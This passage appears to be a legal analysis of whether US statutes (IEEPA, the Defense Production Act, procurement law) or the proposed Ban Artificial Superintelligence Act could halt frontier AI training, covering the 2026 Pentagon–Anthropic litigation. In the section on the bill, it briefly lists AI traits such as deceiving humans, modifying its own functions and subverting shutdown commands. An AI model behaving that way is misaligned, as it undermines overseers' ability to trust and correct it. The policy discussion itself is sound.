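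Chief Justice John Roberts wrote for the majority that to regulate something does not ordinarily mean to tax it. Many federal statutes give officials the power to regulate, but the government could not name one in which that power includes taxing. None of the other verbs in IEEPA's list grants a power to raise revenue. Roberts added that IEEPA covers exports as well as imports. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, so the government's reading would have made part of IEEPA unconstitutional.

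The government also argued that because IEEPA lets a president compel or prohibit imports, it must also allow a milder measure such as a tariff. Roberts answered that a tariff differs in kind from those powers because it collects money from Americans for the Treasury. He expressly left open how far the power to regulate imports extends.

The six justices in the majority differed in their reasoning. Roberts, Neil Gorsuch and Amy Coney Barrett also relied on the major questions doctrine, which requires clear authorization from Congress for a step of vast economic or political importance. Kagan, Sonia Sotomayor and Ketanji Brown Jackson did not join that part of the opinion because they thought an ordinary reading of the statute was enough. Kagan pointed out that 98 of the 99 powers she counted in the statute plainly have nothing to do with revenue, which made the tariff reading "the odd man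 out". Jackson, writing separately, also relied on the 1977 congressional committee reports, which describe a power to control or freeze property transactions in which foreigners have an interest.

Justice Brett Kavanaugh dissented, joined by Clarence Thomas and Samuel Alito. He argued that tariffs have been a standard way to regulate imports since the country's founding. President Nixon imposed a 10% tariff on most imports in 1971, and an appeals court upheld it under the same words in an older law, the Trading with the Enemy Act of 1917. Congress used those words in IEEPA two years after that ruling. Kavanaugh thought anyone paying attention in 1977 would have understood them to include tariffs. The majority replied that one narrow decision from a specialized court had not settled what the words meant.

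### The major questions doctrine and the end of deference

In the cases behind the doctrine, an official claimed a very large power based on a few general words. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Environmental Protection Agency could choose the "best system of emission reduction" for power plants, but the Supreme Court held that this did not allow it to force a nationwide shift away from coal. In *Biden v. Nebraska* (2023), the education secretary could "waive or modify" student loan rules in an emergency, but the Court held that this did not allow him to cancel $430 billion of debt. In both cases the government's reading of the words was possible, but the Court required clearer authorization from Congress.

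Kavanaugh's dissent sets out four factors that the justices use to decide whether Congress has spoken clearly: whether the official claims a new power under an old statute, how earlier officials read that statute, whether the subject fits the official's usual work, and whether the statutory language is obscure. The first two weigh against the example halt, because IEEPA was 49 years old in 2026 and no president had used it to stop an American industry from operating at home. The third is more favorable, since national security is certainly part of a president's usual work. The fourth is mixed, because "prohibit" is plain but the words about foreign interests in property do not obviously describe an American laboratory.

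Gorsuch and Barrett disagree about the purpose of the major questions doctrine. Barrett sees it as common sense about how people give instructions. In her example, a parent hands a babysitter a credit card and says to make sure the kids have fun, which most people would not take as permission for an overnight trip to an amusement park. Gorsuch sees the doctrine as a rule that protects Congress's role under the Constitution, and he would apply it even when the official's reading of the statute is the more natural one. Barrett would accept less direct signs that Congress meant to grant a power, so the government would have a better chance of persuading her in a close case about AI.

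The government asked for exceptions to the major questions doctrine for emergency statutes and for foreign affairs. Roberts rejected both, at least for tariffs. He thought Congress had particular reason to be careful with emergency powers, and noted that dozens of IEEPA emergencies were still running. Only Gorsuch and Barrett joined this part of his opinion, so it does not bind lower courts. Kavanaugh called the foreign affairs question open, counting six justices who would not apply the doctrine there: the three dissenters and the three who do not accept it at all.

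The Supreme Court also weakened the government's legal position in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) by overruling *Chevron v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1984), which had required courts to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. The case arose when herring-fishing companies challenged a rule that made them pay for federal monitors on their boats. Judges now decide for themselves what a statute means, though they may give weight to a view that an agency has held consistently for a long time.

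Before 2024, the Treasury could have issued a rule defining "any interest" in IEEPA so that a small foreign shareholding counted as an interest in everything a company owns. A judge who found the statute unclear and the rule reasonable would have had to accept it. The government would now have to persuade the judge that the rule is right. It would still have one good argument, because the U.S. Code lets the president issue regulations "prescribing definitions" under IEEPA, and *Loper Bright* allows Congress to delegate that power to officials. A court would then ask whether the definition stays within the limits of the Act.

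### What IEEPA could stop

On a natural reading of IEEPA, a president could use it to make frontier training harder. He could bar foreign funds from buying shares in AI laboratories or lending them money for data centers, because a foreign investor's money is plainly foreign property. The Treasury's limits on American investment in Chinese AI companies began under the same Act. The president could also ban imports of advanced AI chips, most of which come from Taiwan. The tariff ruling does not prevent that, and Kagan gave import quotas as an example of what the Act allows.

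Such orders would take time to have much effect. They would hold back new data centers, but the chips already in the country would keep running, and the largest sites could reach the example halt's ceiling within days.

Stopping the training run itself is much harder to justify under IEEPA. The majority in *Learning Resources* described the statute's verbs as ways of "sanctioning foreign actors or controlling domestic actors engaged in foreign commerce". An American company that trains a model in Texas, on chips it has already paid for, is a domestic actor that is not engaged in foreign commerce. The chips may have come from Taiwan, but the manufacturer normally keeps no interest in them after the sale.

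The president would also need to identify a foreign threat. An American company losing control of its own model would be a domestic one. He could reasonably argue instead that foreign spies may steal a model's weights, since a ban would prevent the theft by preventing the model from being trained. He could also argue that China may build superintelligence first. That threat is foreign, but a ban on American development would not stop Chinese developers.

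A court might never test this reasoning. Judges rarely question a president's declaration of an emergency, and in the tariff case the government argued that they have no power to do so. In 2025, however, the Court of International Trade ruled that the drug tariffs did not deal with the threat Trump had declared, because they put pressure on foreign governments without stopping any traffickers. The Supreme Court decided the case on other grounds, so a challenger to a halt could try the argument again.

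### The government's best reply

The government would do best to start with the laboratories' foreign shareholders. Japan's SoftBank is one of OpenAI's largest investors, and the sovereign wealth funds of Singapore and Qatar have invested in Anthropic. Foreigners also own shares in Alphabet and Meta, as they do in nearly every large public company. If these holdings give them "any interest" in the laboratories' chips, the president may, in the statute's words, "prohibit" the chips' "use". The tariff ruling would not prevent this, because a halt raises no revenue.

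Courts have some precedent for looking past the legal owner. In *Global Relief Foundation v. O'Neill* (2002), the government had used IEEPA to freeze the assets of an Islamic charity in Illinois that it suspected of supporting terrorism. The charity was an American corporation and held legal title to its money. The federal appeals court in Chicago still ruled for the government because the charity raised the money to spend on foreigners abroad, and the court gave more weight to who benefited than to who held title.

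A laboratory's foreign investors differ from a charity's beneficiaries. Most own a minority of the shares, and the Supreme Court held in *Dole Food Co. v. Patrickson* (2003) that shareholders do not own a corporation's assets. IEEPA's phrase "any interest" could cover something looser than ownership. But if a small shareholding is enough, IEEPA lets a president who has declared an emergency shut down almost any big company in America. Three justices rejected the tariffs partly because they saw no limit to the power claimed, and the power to shut down companies would be larger.

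The theory would also leave gaps, because a privately held laboratory could buy out its foreign investors and resume training, and one that had never taken foreign money would not be covered at all. The example halt binds everyone in the United States, which IEEPA cannot do on any reading. An order limited to data centers that foreigners own or finance would have a much stronger legal basis.

Finally, the government would ask the courts to defer to it on national security. Kavanaugh's dissent cites precedents for such deference. In *Hamdi v. Rumsfeld* (2004), a general authorization to use force after the September 11 attacks was enough for the military to detain an American citizen. In *Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981), the Court allowed the president to suspend Americans' lawsuits against Iran as part of a deal to free hostages, even though it found that IEEPA's text did not authorize this.

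Gorsuch distinguishes both cases because the president was also using his own powers over war and diplomacy. He accepts that the major questions doctrine may have less force where the president and Congress share authority. The government would claim the same overlap for a halt, since the president is commander in chief. That claim is weak for a rule about what computing private companies do within the United States. In *Youngstown*, the Supreme Court rejected a similar argument for seizing the steel mills.

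Predicting votes is speculative, but the divisions in *Learning Resources* do not look promising for a halt. Roberts, Gorsuch and Barrett would probably ask for clear authorization. Kagan and Sotomayor have read other broad statutes generously, including the one in the coal case, but Kagan described IEEPA's powers as controls on foreign commerce, and a domestic training run is hard to fit into that description.

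The dissents may be no better for the government. Kavanaugh's argument for an exception depended on tariffs being a matter of foreign affairs, and he stressed that they do not apply to goods made in America. Thomas's separate dissent is worse for the government. He thinks Congress may give the president very wide powers over foreign trade but may not, even in the clearest words, let the president make rules for private conduct at home that are enforced by fines or prison. A presidential cap on domestic training, backed by criminal penalties, would be such a rule.

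### Going to court, and ending the emergency

A developer could challenge an IEEPA order in court more easily than an order under the export laws, because IEEPA does not exempt the government from review under the Administrative Procedure Act. The developer could sue the department that carried out the order and argue that it had exceeded its authority under the statute. The case would start in a federal district court, because the Court of International Trade has exclusive jurisdiction only over tariffs and similar trade matters. But IEEPA lets the government show classified evidence to the judge alone, so the developer might never see the main reason for the order.

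If judges suspended their rulings during appeals, as they did in the tariff case, an unlawful halt to superintelligence development could last most of a year.

A lawful emergency order could last much longer. The National Emergencies Act of 1976 makes emergencies easy to renew. According to PolicyRisk's *Title 50, §1622*, an emergency lapses on its anniversary unless the president publishes a renewal notice in the Federal Register and sends it to Congress in the 90 days before that date. The president does not have to prove again that the threat exists. The first IEEPA emergency, which President Carter declared over the Iranian hostage crisis in 1979, is still in force.

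Under the U.S. Code's *National emergencies* section, the president can end an emergency at any time by proclamation, but Congress can end one only by enacting a joint resolution. The law sets short deadlines for committees and floor votes on such a resolution. However, a president who has just declared an emergency would probably veto it, and an override takes two-thirds of both chambers.

The National Emergencies Act of 1976 originally let both chambers of Congress end an emergency by concurrent resolution, which the president cannot veto. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court held that Congress cannot change people's legal rights without presenting a bill to the president. Congress replaced the concurrent resolution with a joint resolution in 1985, according to a note in the U.S. Code.

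The new method has hardly ever worked. Greene (2025), in *National Emergencies Act*, a guide for congressional staff, counts 16 resolutions to end an emergency, of which one became law. President Biden signed that one, *Public Law 118–3* (U.S. Congress, 2023), which ended the Covid-19 emergency. In 2019 both chambers voted to end Trump's emergency at the Mexican border, but he vetoed the resolution, and the House fell well short of the votes to override him.

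Roberts gave this as a reason to read IEEPA cautiously, since under the government's interpretation only a veto-proof majority could have stopped the tariffs. Gorsuch added that Congress may find a power almost impossible to recover once a court has read it into an old statute, because few presidents would sign it away. A simple majority in Congress therefore could not end a halt on training under IEEPA over the president's veto, but the next president could end it by proclamation or by letting the renewal date pass.

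## Defense production and procurement: the Pentagon's 2026 dispute with Anthropic

The Defense Production Act of 1950 (DPA) gives the president direct power over companies inside the United States. Unlike the sanctions law, it requires no foreign party, and it does not currently require a declared emergency. In February 2026 the Pentagon threatened to use the DPA against Anthropic, then turned to procurement law, which governs whom the government may refuse to buy from. The two sides have been in court since.

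### Two refusals and a Friday deadline

American defense and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024, and in July 2025 the company won a two-year Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for military customers prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a machine selects and attacks targets by itself. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes what happened next, mostly from undisputed facts.

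In fall 2025 the Pentagon, which the administration calls the Department of War, asked Anthropic to drop every restriction on the use of Claude and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two, on autonomous killing and mass surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing and that AI allows surveillance on a scale existing law never anticipated. He also offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

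On Tuesday, February 24, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Amodei until 5:00 p.m. that Friday to agree. If Anthropic refused, Hegseth said, he would label it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon and everyone who worked with it. He said he might instead invoke the DPA, declare the company essential to national security and compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. The two threats were hard to reconcile, since one treated Anthropic as a danger to the military and the other as essential to it.

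Amodei refused publicly on Thursday. On Friday afternoon President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and about an hour later Hegseth announced the supply-chain label on X. He added that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic". The formal letters reached Anthropic on March 4. Hegseth never invoked the DPA, so no court has ruled on whether he could have.

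### What the DPA lets a president order

Congress passed the DPA with seven titles at the start of the Korean War and let four of them lapse in 1953, including the one that allowed the president to requisition property. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) describes the three that remain. Title I lets the president direct contracts and supplies, Title III pays companies to expand production, and Title VII holds definitions and general powers. A halt would have to rely mainly on Title I.

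Title I lets the president require a company to fill defense orders before its other orders, and the government uses this power routinely. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, calls the power well established, including for software.

Title I also lets the president make a company accept a contract it is able to perform, and "allocate materials, services, and facilities" on whatever conditions he thinks necessary or appropriate for national defense. The government used the allocation power to ration aluminum and copper during the Korean War. It has seldom used it since, though the emergency agency FEMA relied on it in April 2020 to keep masks and gloves from leaving the country. Rozenshtein quotes James Baker, a former military appeals judge, who describes the wording as the kind that "executive branch lawyers sneak into legislation when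 no one is watching".

Under Commerce Department regulations, a supplier may reject a priority order for something it does not supply, or from a buyer who will not meet its usual terms of sale, unless the department directs otherwise. Much of the February argument was therefore about whether Claude without usage restrictions was the same product on different terms or a new one. Rozenshtein thinks the breadth of the allocation wording slightly favors the government on that question, but that an order to retrain the model would be much harder to defend.

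Under the Act, the president may control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market only if he finds that it is "a scarce and critical material essential to the national defense". He must also find that defense needs cannot otherwise be met without disrupting the civilian market badly enough to cause appreciable hardship.

Title VII, which lets the president collect information from industry, is the only part of the DPA that a president has formally used on frontier AI. Biden's October 2023 executive order required companies to report when they trained, or planned to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations, the same as the ceiling in the example halt. They also had to report the results of their safety tests and how they protected the weights. Anyone who owned a very large computing cluster had to report it. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a permanent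 requirement to report quarterly, but Trump repealed the order in January 2025 before the department had finished the rule.

The reporting duty could not stop a training run, but it would still be useful for a halt because the government would learn which companies were close to the ceiling and where their chips were. A president could probably restore it quickly, though critics doubted that a power meant for studying the defense industry could support permanent reporting by a civilian industry.

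Penalties under the DPA are small. A willful violation of a Title I order carries up to a year in prison and a $10,000 fine, although general sentencing law allows a larger fine for a company, up to twice its gain from the violation. The export and sanctions laws allow prison terms of up to 20 years. To stop a billion-dollar training run, the government would do better to seek an injunction, which the DPA also allows, because executives who ignored it could be jailed for contempt.

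The Act shields companies from damages for anything that results from complying with a DPA order, even if a court later finds the order invalid. Eastern Air Lines won a verdict of about $24.5 million against the aircraft maker McDonnell Douglas over jets that arrived late because military production took priority during the Vietnam War. In 1976 a federal appeals court overturned the verdict, holding that the Act protected the manufacturer even where officials had made their requests informally. A cloud company that switched off a customer's training run under a DPA order would have the same protection.

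### Could allocation stop a training run?

The Defense Production Act would give the government more legal support for a halt than the export or sanctions laws. It covers "facilities" as well as materials, and a data center is plainly a facility. The Act defines national defense to include protecting critical infrastructure, so officials could argue that a halt protects power grids and banks from AI-driven attacks. Under the Commerce Department's regulations, an allocation order can also make a company stop producing an item or forbid it to use particular materials or facilities.

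The Korean War controls provide a precedent for banning a new technology. In late 1951 the National Production Authority, which ran the controls, prohibited the manufacture of color television sets, weeks after CBS put its first sets on sale. It lifted the ban in 1953. A year before the television order, the agency had stopped builders from starting construction of bowling alleys and other places of amusement. Both orders bound private companies that had no defense contract and prohibited work that was otherwise legal.

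But officials stopped color television because the sets used scarce materials and skilled labor that the war effort needed, not because anyone thought the sets were dangerous. Each of the Korean War bans moved resources from a less urgent use to a more urgent one, which is the ordinary meaning of "allocate". The example halt would not shift resources to a more urgent use. Its purpose is to prevent certain models from existing, and it would be just as necessary if chips were plentiful and free.

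The government could answer that the halt frees chips for other work, such as running existing models for hospitals or the Army. For that to count as an allocation, officials would have to name a defense program that was short of computing and show that it needed the chips. They could do that for some chips, but hardly for every chip in the country that might be used in a large training run. The department's regulations also say that it will use allocation only where priority orders cannot meet defense needs or would cause severe and prolonged disruption. It could amend those regulations, though a challenger would ask why.

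The condition on civilian rationing adds to the difficulty. AI chips are scarce and arguably critical, so the president could probably make the first finding honestly. The second would be much harder, because the Pentagon can get the chips it needs by having its orders filled first. Government lawyers might reply that no finding is required, since limiting what owners do with chips they already have does not control how anyone distributes them. That reply would weaken their case, because it is hard to argue that an order allocates chips if it has nothing to do with their distribution.

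Allocating newly made chips would be more conventional. The president could direct Nvidia's deliveries to approved customers and away from frontier laboratories, which would slow the growth of training. But this would not affect the chips already installed, which are enough for training runs above the ceiling.

The government could in theory place compulsory priority orders for so much computing that a laboratory had none left to train its own models, but it would have to pay for all of it. At an assumed $2 an hour for each H100, filling a site the size of the Anthropic–Amazon data center in Indiana would cost about $12 billion a year. The Defense Department's entire DPA budget request for fiscal 2027 is about $30.4 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service, most of it for things like missiles and minerals.

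The law offers less support for cutting off electricity, though that looks simpler. The DPA designates energy as a strategic and critical material, but this designation gives the president no new power to allocate electricity or fuel, so he would have to rely on the general word "materials". In January 2001, during California's energy crisis, Presidents Clinton and Bush used the Act to make gas suppliers keep selling to a utility that was running out of money, so the precedent is for keeping energy flowing. A power cut would also stop everything else in a data center, including work that the example halt permits.

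Every recent use of the Act has aimed to increase production. Trump invoked it in April 2026 to expand natural gas capacity, and in October his administration used it to raise fuel output (CBS News, *Trump to use the Defense Production Act*). In *The Defense Production Act*, Grabow (2026) complains that presidents of both parties have made it a general-purpose tool for subsidizing favored industries under an ever wider idea of national defense. That criticism helps the government a little, since it shows how far officials have already stretched the term "national defense." But a judge would find 70 years of presidents using the Act to get more of something, and no case of one using it to prevent a product because the product was dangerous.

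I think a court would probably reject a general ban on these grounds, and the major questions doctrine would make that more likely. The government would still have better odds than under the sanctions law, because Congress undoubtedly meant the DPA to let presidents give orders to American companies. Its odds would be even better for a narrow, temporary order, such as one moving a specific data center to military work during a war.

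Developers could easily challenge a DPA order in court. The DPA exempts agencies from most of the Administrative Procedure Act's decision-making rules but, unlike the export law, not from its judicial review provisions. A company would probably obey under protest and ask for a temporary restraining order, which a judge can grant within days. Rozenshtein points out that Hegseth did not need to win in court, because a credible threat might have been enough to change Anthropic's behavior. The threat was not enough, though other laboratories had reportedly already accepted the Pentagon's terms.

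### An expiry date every few years

Congress has never made the DPA's main powers permanent. It has renewed them more than 50 times, usually for a few years at a time. They lapsed after September 30, 2025, because Congress had not renewed them. Congress later revived them until September 30, 2026, and then extended them to December 11, 2026. Unless Congress extends them again, an allocation order signed in the first week of December would rely on powers due to expire within days.

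If Title I of the DPA lapsed, the government could no longer enforce an allocation order against new violations. Companies that had obeyed the order while it was valid would still be permanently protected from lawsuits over doing so. But a laboratory that had kept its chips and staff ready could start training the next day and finish a run above the ceiling during a lapse of only a few days. A halt under the DPA would therefore depend on Congress always renewing the law on time.

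The DPA Modernization Act of 2026 (H.R. 7688) would move the DPA's expiry date to September 30, 2031. The House Financial Services Committee approved it 41 to 0 in April, but as of mid-August nobody had introduced a Senate version. The bill would also limit the president's use of Title I priority and allocation powers to addressing a declared national emergency, a declared natural disaster or a public health emergency. This would be a minor obstacle to a halt, but officials would have to say publicly that frontier training was an emergency and then defend an order that addressed it.

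A related power that does not expire, in the Selective Service Act of 1948, lets the president place compulsory orders for goods the armed forces need and take over the plant of a company that refuses. Justice Black mentioned this power in the steel seizure case, where the government admitted that it had not met the conditions for using it. The takeover power applies to companies that turn down a military order, so a laboratory could keep its data center by filling the order.

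### The supply-chain laws

After February 27, the Pentagon relied on two procurement statutes that each let it exclude a supplier whose products someone might use to tamper with government systems.

Section 3252 of Title 10, which dates from a 2010 defense bill, covers national security systems, such as those for intelligence or commanding troops. It defines a supply-chain risk as the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage such a system, maliciously add an unwanted function or otherwise subvert it. To exclude a supplier, the defense secretary must find in writing that exclusion is necessary and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available, and must tell congressional committees what other measures he considered.

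Section 4713 of Title 41, enacted by the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, applies to agencies generally. It requires similar written findings but defines supply chain risk more loosely. The risk may come from "any person" and includes extracting data from a product or otherwise manipulating it. An agency can refuse contracts with the supplier and bar other contractors from using the supplier on the agency's work. It must normally warn the supplier first, but it can act at once if it finds an urgent national security need.

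Hegseth sent Anthropic one letter under each law. The company had to challenge them separately, because Congress requires disputes under section 4713 to go directly to the federal appeals court in Washington, while a case about section 3252 starts in a district court. Anthropic filed both challenges on March 9, with the section 3252 case in San Francisco.

### San Francisco: retaliation

On March 26, Judge Rita Lin issued a preliminary injunction blocking the government's actions. On August 27, she ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims, including retaliation for speech.

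To prove retaliation, Anthropic had to show that it had engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would deter an ordinary speaker, and that the speech was a substantial reason for the response. Much of the evidence came from Hegseth's own post, in which he accused the company of "arrogance" and corporate virtue-signaling. The Pentagon also wrote in a memo that the risk had grown partly because Anthropic was becoming "increasingly hostile" in the press. The government then had to show that it would have done the same if Anthropic had refused the terms without speaking publicly. Lin found that the government had not shown this. Anthropic's restrictions had been in place for two years, during which officials praised the product and gave the company a Top Secret clearance.

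The Pentagon's other conduct hurt its case. Hegseth had proposed using the DPA on Anthropic days before calling the company a threat. On March 4, the day after he signed the designation, an under secretary emailed Amodei about the contract, writing "we are very close here". By April, officials were discussing how agencies might use Anthropic's new Mythos model.

Lin also held that Anthropic did not fit the definition in section 3252, which she read as aimed at covert attacks by hostile actors, not at a supplier that openly insists on contract terms. The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic had a back door into deployed models, and it had no evidence against the company's account that Anthropic cannot alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has it. Officials had written that no milder measure was available but had not explained which ones they had considered, and they had given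 Anthropic no notice before acting.

The government did not defend Hegseth's ban on contractors' commercial dealings with Anthropic. It conceded that no statute authorized the ban and argued that nobody should have taken the post literally. Anthropic lost one broad claim, that Trump's order violated the separation of powers. Lin stressed that the Pentagon remained free to choose another AI supplier.

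### Washington: a lawful exclusion

On April 8, the appeals court reached the opposite result on the other letter, refusing to suspend the exclusion while the case went on, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against the prospect of courts managing how the military obtained AI during an active conflict.

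At the hearing in May, two of the three judges sounded doubtful about Anthropic's case. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* quotes Judge Neomi Rao calling the model "a fundamental black box", and Judge Gregory Katsas worried that it was unpredictable. But the third, Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, called Hegseth's decision a "spectacular overreach".

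On September 25, the D.C. Circuit ruled for the government by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Katsas's opinion for the court found ample support for the Pentagon's view that Claude posed a risk. Anthropic admits that it trains restrictions into the model, and those restrictions had more than once stopped government users from doing what they wanted. A dispute over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in a military operation then under way had also left officials unsure that the model would perform when needed.

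Lin had seen much of the same evidence and found it unconvincing. The best-documented refusals were at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which had been using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic fixed the problem. Amodei had also told the Pentagon before the designation that he had no objection to the military operation.

Katsas also rejected the constitutional claims. Anthropic had received prompt notice and a fair chance to contest the decision afterwards. In his view, the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing a contract term that officials thought essential, not for wanting more regulation of AI. Henderson dissented.

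Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on October 13 to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes its argument that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors with no evidence of hostility or bad motive. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, objects that the judges relied on a dictionary for key parts of the ruling even though Congress had described the threats it had in mind. The industry group CCIA, in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), worries about uncertainty for every contractor.

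The request was still pending in November. *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse 2026) predicts that the full court will take the case, because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. If the full court declines, Anthropic can ask the Supreme Court to hear the case.

### How much deference a halt would get

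The two rulings conflict less than they appear to. They interpret different statutes, and "any person" covers an American supplier with no hostile intent much more naturally than "an adversary" does. Lin also reviewed a government-wide ban and a boycott, while the appeals court reviewed only the Pentagon's decision about its own supply chain. The courts mainly disagree about motive. Lin read the designation as punishment for criticism, and the appeals court read it as the result of a failed negotiation.

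The appeals ruling could help the government defend a halt on one point. The judges accepted a model's unpredictability, combined with officials' distrust of its supplier, as enough, without requiring the Pentagon to prove that Claude would fail. If officials testified that training above 10^26 operations was dangerous, judges who reasoned the same way would be unlikely to demand proof.

But both courts were reviewing what the government said was a purchasing decision, and the law has long given the government wide freedom to choose its suppliers. A ban on training would regulate what companies do with their own money and machines. The main dispute over the example halt would be whether Congress had authorized it, and expert judgment about danger would not settle that. Lin gave the Pentagon what she called maximum deference and still ruled against it, because its facts did not fit the statute's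 words.

Motive would also matter. An order against one outspoken laboratory, issued after officials had insulted it on social media, would invite the claim that succeeded in San Francisco. A ceiling that applied to every developer would largely avoid that claim.

### Enforcing a halt through federal contracts

The government could refuse to buy from any company that trained models above the ceiling. The appeals ruling suggests that the Pentagon could begin by making a promise not to exceed the ceiling an essential term of its AI contracts and turning away companies that refused it. A laboratory would struggle to argue that this was retaliation for speech.

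The supply-chain statutes would not support much more. They concern tampering with products the government buys. If a laboratory trains a giant model for its own use and sells the Pentagon a small one, the giant model adds no obvious risk to the small one. Section 4713 lets an agency exclude a supplier from work done for that agency, but a contractor may still use the supplier in its other business.

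A president might instead use the Procurement Act of 1949, which lets the president set purchasing policy to promote economy and efficiency. In 1979 the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., allowed President Carter to use it to make contractors follow his wage and price guidelines. When President Biden used it to require Covid vaccination of contractors' employees, three federal appeals courts kept the rule blocked because they doubted that a purchasing law reached that far, while a fourth sided with him. A ban on large training runs is about as loosely connected to efficient purchasing as the vaccine rule was.

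Such a clause would reach far if it survived. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle share the Pentagon's main cloud contract, and SpaceX, which owns xAI, is one of the government's largest suppliers. If contractors could neither train above the ceiling nor rent chips to anyone who did, a laboratory like Anthropic would have few places left to train. The Institute for Law & AI thought in 2024 that a ban on contractors dealing with non-compliant developers would probably hold up in court. The government's concession in San Francisco makes that forecast look optimistic, at least without a new statute. Congress has passed a statute for a similar purpose, and since 2020 the government has refused to contract with companies that use certain equipment from the Chinese manufacturers Huawei and ZTE.

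Financial losses are a weaker deterrent than prison. Anthropic told the court that the full set of measures could cost it several billion dollars in 2026 revenue, and more than a hundred alarmed business customers contacted it. The section 4713 exclusion stayed in force all year, but Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 three months after the exclusion began. A company that expects superintelligence to be worth trillions of dollars might give up government work and keep developing it.

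The March 3 letter made Anthropic's exclusion permanent, but Hegseth or any successor can withdraw the exclusion whenever the Pentagon wants the product back.

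## A new licensing law: the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Congress wrote the president's existing powers for exports, foreign property, military supply and government purchasing, and none of them clearly covers an American company that trains a model in the United States with its own money. A new statute could cover such a company. On September 23, 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S. 5493 in the Senate).

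### What the bill would forbid

The bill combines a permanent ban with a temporary pause. The ban covers superintelligence, which the bill defines by comparison with human abilities or by a capacity to destroy or disempower humanity. It also covers systems that fall well short of that definition. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), no person may develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", meaning any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence. The bill lists six such characteristics, and a system with any one of them is banned. The first is the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) also lists deceiving humans, modifying its own functions, and helping to design nuclear, chemical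 or biological weapons.

The Sanders–Casar bill's ban on possession is unusual. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would stop developers from deploying models trained with more than 10^26 operations unless they took part in a federal testing program. LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* puts the fine at $1 million or more a day. As introduced, that bill counts a model as deployed only when someone outside the developer gets access, so a company could train any model and use it in-house. Under the Sanders–Casar bill, in-house use also counts as deployment, and a company would break the law merely by keeping the weights of a model with a listed trait.

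*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary that Sanders and Casar released on September 3, would make a new cabinet department, advised by an expert board, responsible for such models. The department would monitor frontier models at every stage and supervise both the removal of abilities such as subverting shutdown commands and the destruction of any superintelligence. Deleting a file of weights takes minutes, but inspectors would find it much harder to establish that no copy survives on a backup server or with a former employee. The ban on possession helps with this, since anyone who kept a copy would be committing a crime for as long as they had it.

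The pause applies to "advanced" AI. Stan (2026) reports in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* that the sponsors set the threshold at 10^25 training operations, a tenth of the ceiling in the example halt. The Anthropic–Amazon site in Indiana could pass that threshold in about ten hours, and a company with 10,000 H100 chips could pass it in about a month, so the pause would bind many more developers than the example halt does. After the pause, a company would need a federal charter to build or sell advanced AI. It would have to submit its plans before development and get final approval before public release.

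Under the bill, the pause lasts until the new department is fully staffed and has set clear rules. It could continue indefinitely if a president who disliked the law never nominated a secretary or the Senate never confirmed one. A president who wanted to end the pause could hire quickly and publish minimal rules. Developers could sue in either case, but courts can order an agency to take only specific steps that the law requires, and they cannot order the Senate to confirm anyone. In March 2026, Sanders had proposed a different end condition in the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026), which would block the construction of new data centers until Congress passed a law on AI's dangers. That bill would still allow training runs in existing data centers.

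People who violate or try to evade the ban or the pause would face up to 20 years in prison. Companies would face the "corporate death penalty", which the trade outlet MeriTalk explains as forced dissolution. Congress has given judges similar power before, in the 1970 racketeering law (RICO), which lets a court order the dissolution of an enterprise if it protects the rights of innocent people. A judge would probably look for a milder remedy before dissolving a company like Alphabet, most of whose business has nothing to do with frontier training. The threat would be more credible against a company that does little besides frontier training.

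### The bill's chances and its critics

The bill is unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, where lawmakers have struggled to agree on much milder AI rules, according to Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026). President Trump told the UN General Assembly that same week that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI and that whoever wins superintelligence wins. The bill expires when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, unless both chambers pass it first.

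In November, Casar told the podcast *Machine Gods* that a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs and builds better AI, would be an important priority in the new Congress and might attract Republicans. By Reason's count, the phrase "recursive self-improvement" appears once in the September bill, without a definition. The sponsors of a skinny bill would have to define it, and the bill would have to regulate how a company uses its models, which a ceiling on training runs would not do.

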